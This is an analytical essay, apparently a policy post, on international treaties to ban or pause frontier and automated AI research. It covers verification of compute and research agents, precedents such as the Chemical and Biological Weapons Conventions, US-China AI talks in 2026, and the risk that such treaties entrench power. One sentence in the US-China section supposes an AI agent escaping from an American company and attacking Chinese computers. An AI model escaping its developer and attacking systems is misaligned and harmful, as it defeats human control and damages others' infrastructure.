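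*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes how a ban on research might work. Each country would have an agency that tells researchers which work is off limits, punishes violations in proportion to their severity, and gives people a secure way to report a banned discovery they made by accident. An annotation suggests that members could explore treating deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. A ban like this covers automated research more directly than any cap on training, because existing models could keep looking for better algorithms without another training run.

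#### Plan A's openness

Under Plan A, countries would reveal their research to each other. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the hope that countries could then learn which work is dangerous and stop doing it. Unlike under MIRI's agreement, regulators would not have to guess in advance which ideas to ban. But the trailing country would learn the leader's methods, which Amodei wants to keep from China. Neither side could take back what it had revealed if the deal collapsed.

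The plan does try to make gains in hardware reversible. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which covers an interview with the AI Futures Project's Daniel Kokotajlo, describes two ways to do this. Each country could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres. Or each could build its new data centres in a third country where its rival could destroy them without starting a world war, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Either arrangement would greatly reduce what a country could gain by breaking the deal, but it would also let a rival, or anyone who hacked the switch, shut down computers that hospitals and banks may depend on by then.

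#### Who decides under a conditional treaty

The conditional treaty seems the easiest to sign because it postpones the hardest decisions. Scholefield and colleagues found that training thresholds in earlier proposals ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, and they leave the choice of threshold to the safety institutes.

Those institutes would also have to decide when to stop a model. Evaluations are too immature to certify that a system is safe. A model that fails a test for a dangerous ability probably lacks it, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. The US and China could therefore disagree about the same results. They might also see different results, because an institute may only be able to run the most sensitive tests on its own country's models. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no single official institute, though five Chinese bodies together did similar work.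 Their provisions name nobody to settle a dispute in which one country's institute wants to pause a model and the other's does not.

A compute threshold also works poorly for automated research. A company could use thousands of copies of an approved model to improve its algorithms, and the treaty would require no new audit until the company trained a model above the threshold.

### What inspectors could see

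Large training runs are hard to hide. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that they need a lot of physical equipment, often in large data centres, which makes them easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial intelligence the most feasible way to check compliance with a treaty, followed by remote sensing, such as satellite imagery, and then inspections. They rank monitoring devices built into chips last because these need more research. The plan in Kokotajlo's interview assumes that about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that governments could declare. Verification hardware would cost several billion dollars at first and add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

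Automated research leaves a much fainter trace:

| Evidence | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | The most AI researchers a country could run at once | What the chips are doing |
| Data-centre inspections | Undeclared chips, or equipment set up for a large training run | Research agents on chips declared for serving customers |
| Records of computation | Large runs, unexplained jobs and, with enough detail, the share spent on experiments | The purpose of a job, and any work on unrecorded chips |
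| Interviews | How much research staff delegate to AI, and whether colleagues have moved to a secret project | Anything staff don't know or are afraid to reveal |
| Informants | The existence of a programme that nobody declared | Programmes that very few people know about |

Suppose one chip can run ten research agents (an invented figure). A company with 30,000 agents, about as many as Anthropic had in August, would then need 3,000 chips, or 1% of a data centre that holds 300,000. Inspectors would struggle to tell an agent designing a new training method from one writing software for a customer unless they could read what the agents write, and few governments would let a rival do that. The fully checkable data centre that IFP wants the US to build might eventually help, by confirming what kind of work chips do without exposing the content.

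A change in algorithms is even harder to detect. The improvement may fit in a short file, which a lab can copy in seconds and run on the same chips without using more power. A lab that replaced most of its engineers with AI agents could also look the same in satellite images.

The draft treaty in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would also monitor people. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where the most relevant ones live and work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. This might work today, since MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. But automation would undermine it, because a secret project with capable research agents would need fewer experts, leaving fewer people who could refuse to take part or tell an inspector. Monitoring people works best if it starts before AI does most of the research. After that, records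 of what the agents did could replace some of the researchers' testimony, if inspectors could trust that nobody had altered them.

Secret projects also matter more during a pause. Under Plan A's figure, 1.5% of chips escape tracking. If the two countries hold equal shares of the rest and one of them secretly controls all the untracked chips, its secret project would have about 3% as much computing power as its rival's open programme (1.5/49.25). Kokotajlo's claim that such a project couldn't keep up is plausible while the open programmes keep improving, but once they pause, the secret project has as long as the pause lasts to catch up. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

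### What earlier treaties suggest

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows how a treaty can attract members. Members had to stop buying those chemicals from non-members, and later to stop selling to them, so staying out meant losing most of the market. Poorer countries that joined got help paying for substitutes. Every country eventually joined. Scholefield and colleagues cite research finding that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement.

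Trade measures could work on most countries in AI too, because advanced chips come from a small number of suppliers. MIRI proposes combining sanctions with access to monitored AI infrastructure for countries that join. These measures would do little to bring in the US or China, which would have to lead the coalition. The US already limits China's access to chips, and China has responded by building more of its own. Unlike chemical companies, which could sell substitutes for the products they gave up, an AI company that stopped frontier development would have nothing comparable to sell.

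The protocol had a further advantage over a treaty on algorithms, because anyone can sample the air for banned gases, and algorithms leave no trace there. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years, and later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, relies on inspections. By 2023 its inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. Undeclared weapons proved harder to eliminate. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but the convention's investigators later concluded that Syria's air force had continued to use chemical weapons. Members can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

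When a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention demands a challenge inspection, it goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. MIRI's agreement would instead require approval from a council that would initially consist of the US and China and act unanimously, so it appears that either country could block an inspection of itself. The chemical convention's rule would fix this, because both members of a two-country council would have to vote against an inspection to stop it, and the country that asked for it would always get it.

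The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspections. The Soviet Union joined and secretly expanded its weapons programme to employ tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments grasped the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Soviet officials also seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating, and had no way under the convention to check.

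Biology is probably the closest of these precedents to automated research, because the same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons, and much of the evidence is in people's heads. A treaty that banned some AI research without giving inspectors access to staff and records would repeat the convention's main mistake. Pasechnik's defection is also a reason to pay and protect informants, but it came some 15 years after the violation began, and AI research moves too fast for a treaty's members to wait that long.

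### Where the US and China stand

The US and China are discussing a much smaller measure than any of these treaties. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system on 20 September 2026 for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. The talks did not cover controls on chip exports. China's commerce ministry said this round of trade negotiations included the countries' first dialogue on AI (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

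Both governments confirmed the arrangement after the leaders' meeting in Washington that week. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly identical statements, which announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the subject "super intelligence" and promised another exchange by November, while China's State Council called it AI and promised one in November. Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China was willing to keep talking but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, as Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports.

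In November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Bessent also expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. Sharing them could prepare the two countries for a conditional treaty, which would require each to trust the other's tests. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that neither side had publicly said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, an analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents to them. Neither government seems to have announced that the November round took place.

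The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi Jinping called for closer coordination to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump told the wider summit that the US opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* mentions a Fox News report in which Trump said that both leaders wanted regulations. He may have meant national rules or a deal between the two countries, but the statements are hard to reconcile.

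The most concrete result is that, according to Bessent on 20 November, Trump and Xi agreed to keep a human involved in any major military operation. He added that this would not affect the contest for AI supremacy and that American companies had to keep their lead, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

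Nothing announced so far limits training or automated research, or lets either country inspect the other. An incident channel is still useful, because an agent that escapes from an American company could attack Chinese computers, and China could mistake this for a deliberate attack. But a government would use the channel after something had gone wrong, and automated research could speed up greatly without causing an incident.

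### Is a treaty feasible?

Many researchers think a binding treaty is unrealistic, at least for now, and would rather build up norms and non-binding agreements. Scholefield and colleagues describe their reasons, which include rivalry between states, policy differences between the US, China and the EU, and the time it takes to negotiate and ratify an agreement. The autumn's talks between the US and China support this view. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results may be near the most the two countries can agree on, because China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up.

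The usual reply is that rivals have signed arms control agreements before, when both feared the same disaster, and that a serious AI incident could change what is politically possible. MIRI expects its agreement to happen in stages as political will grows. Scholefield and colleagues also accept that people may act only after concrete harm, and recommend incident reporting partly for that reason. This is plausible, but it relies on an accident that frightens governments and is still small enough to recover from.

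How quickly a treaty takes effect also matters. The Montreal Protocol took effect less than 16 months after countries first signed it. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years, after over a decade of negotiation. If METR's forecast of almost fully automated AI research by 2032 is roughly right, a treaty that took as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention would probably come too late. Plan A also needs one to two years to develop its verification technology, and it assumes that computing power will become untrackable after about ten years.

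The sceptics are probably right that neither country will sign a strict treaty soon, but that is a weak reason to put off the preparations, which cost little and need no treaty. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that near-term research and policy can reduce the cost of later verification and the security concerns it raises. Each country could start by counting its own chips and testing inspection methods at home. Non-binding agreements could help too, but they leave governments with the same temptation to defect that companies have.

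### Would a treaty entrench power?

A treaty could also be dangerous if it succeeded. Under MIRI's agreement, the US and China would initially share control of the council, and the coalition would press other countries to accept limits that those two had written. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a discouraging comparison, because it recognised five nuclear powers in 1968 and all five still have their weapons. Governments would also gain new powers over their own citizens, such as tracking researchers' movements and deciding which ideas are legal. They could easily use these powers against critics, especially in countries without independent courts. MIRI lists authoritarianism enabled by the agreement among the subjects for its follow-up work.

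Supporters can reply that a race might concentrate power even more, by giving one company or government control of the first superintelligence. That comparison is fair if the race is likely to end that way, but this depends on the same disputed forecasts as the case for a halt. For people who expect automated research to hit bottlenecks, a halt would mean a lasting increase in state power to prevent something they don't expect.

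Some of the danger depends on how a treaty is drafted. The conditional treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and it does not exempt an international laboratory, so it is at least not intended to favour any developer. Plan A would eventually include every country that has a major AI programme or controls part of the chip supply chain, and each would regulate its own companies. A treaty could also share the benefits of AI with countries that agree not to build frontier models, and limit inspections to named kinds of research.

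It could also expire unless members renewed it every few years, so that smaller countries could refuse to continue an arrangement that served only its founders. But a known end date encourages cheating shortly before it, as it does in an agreement between companies.
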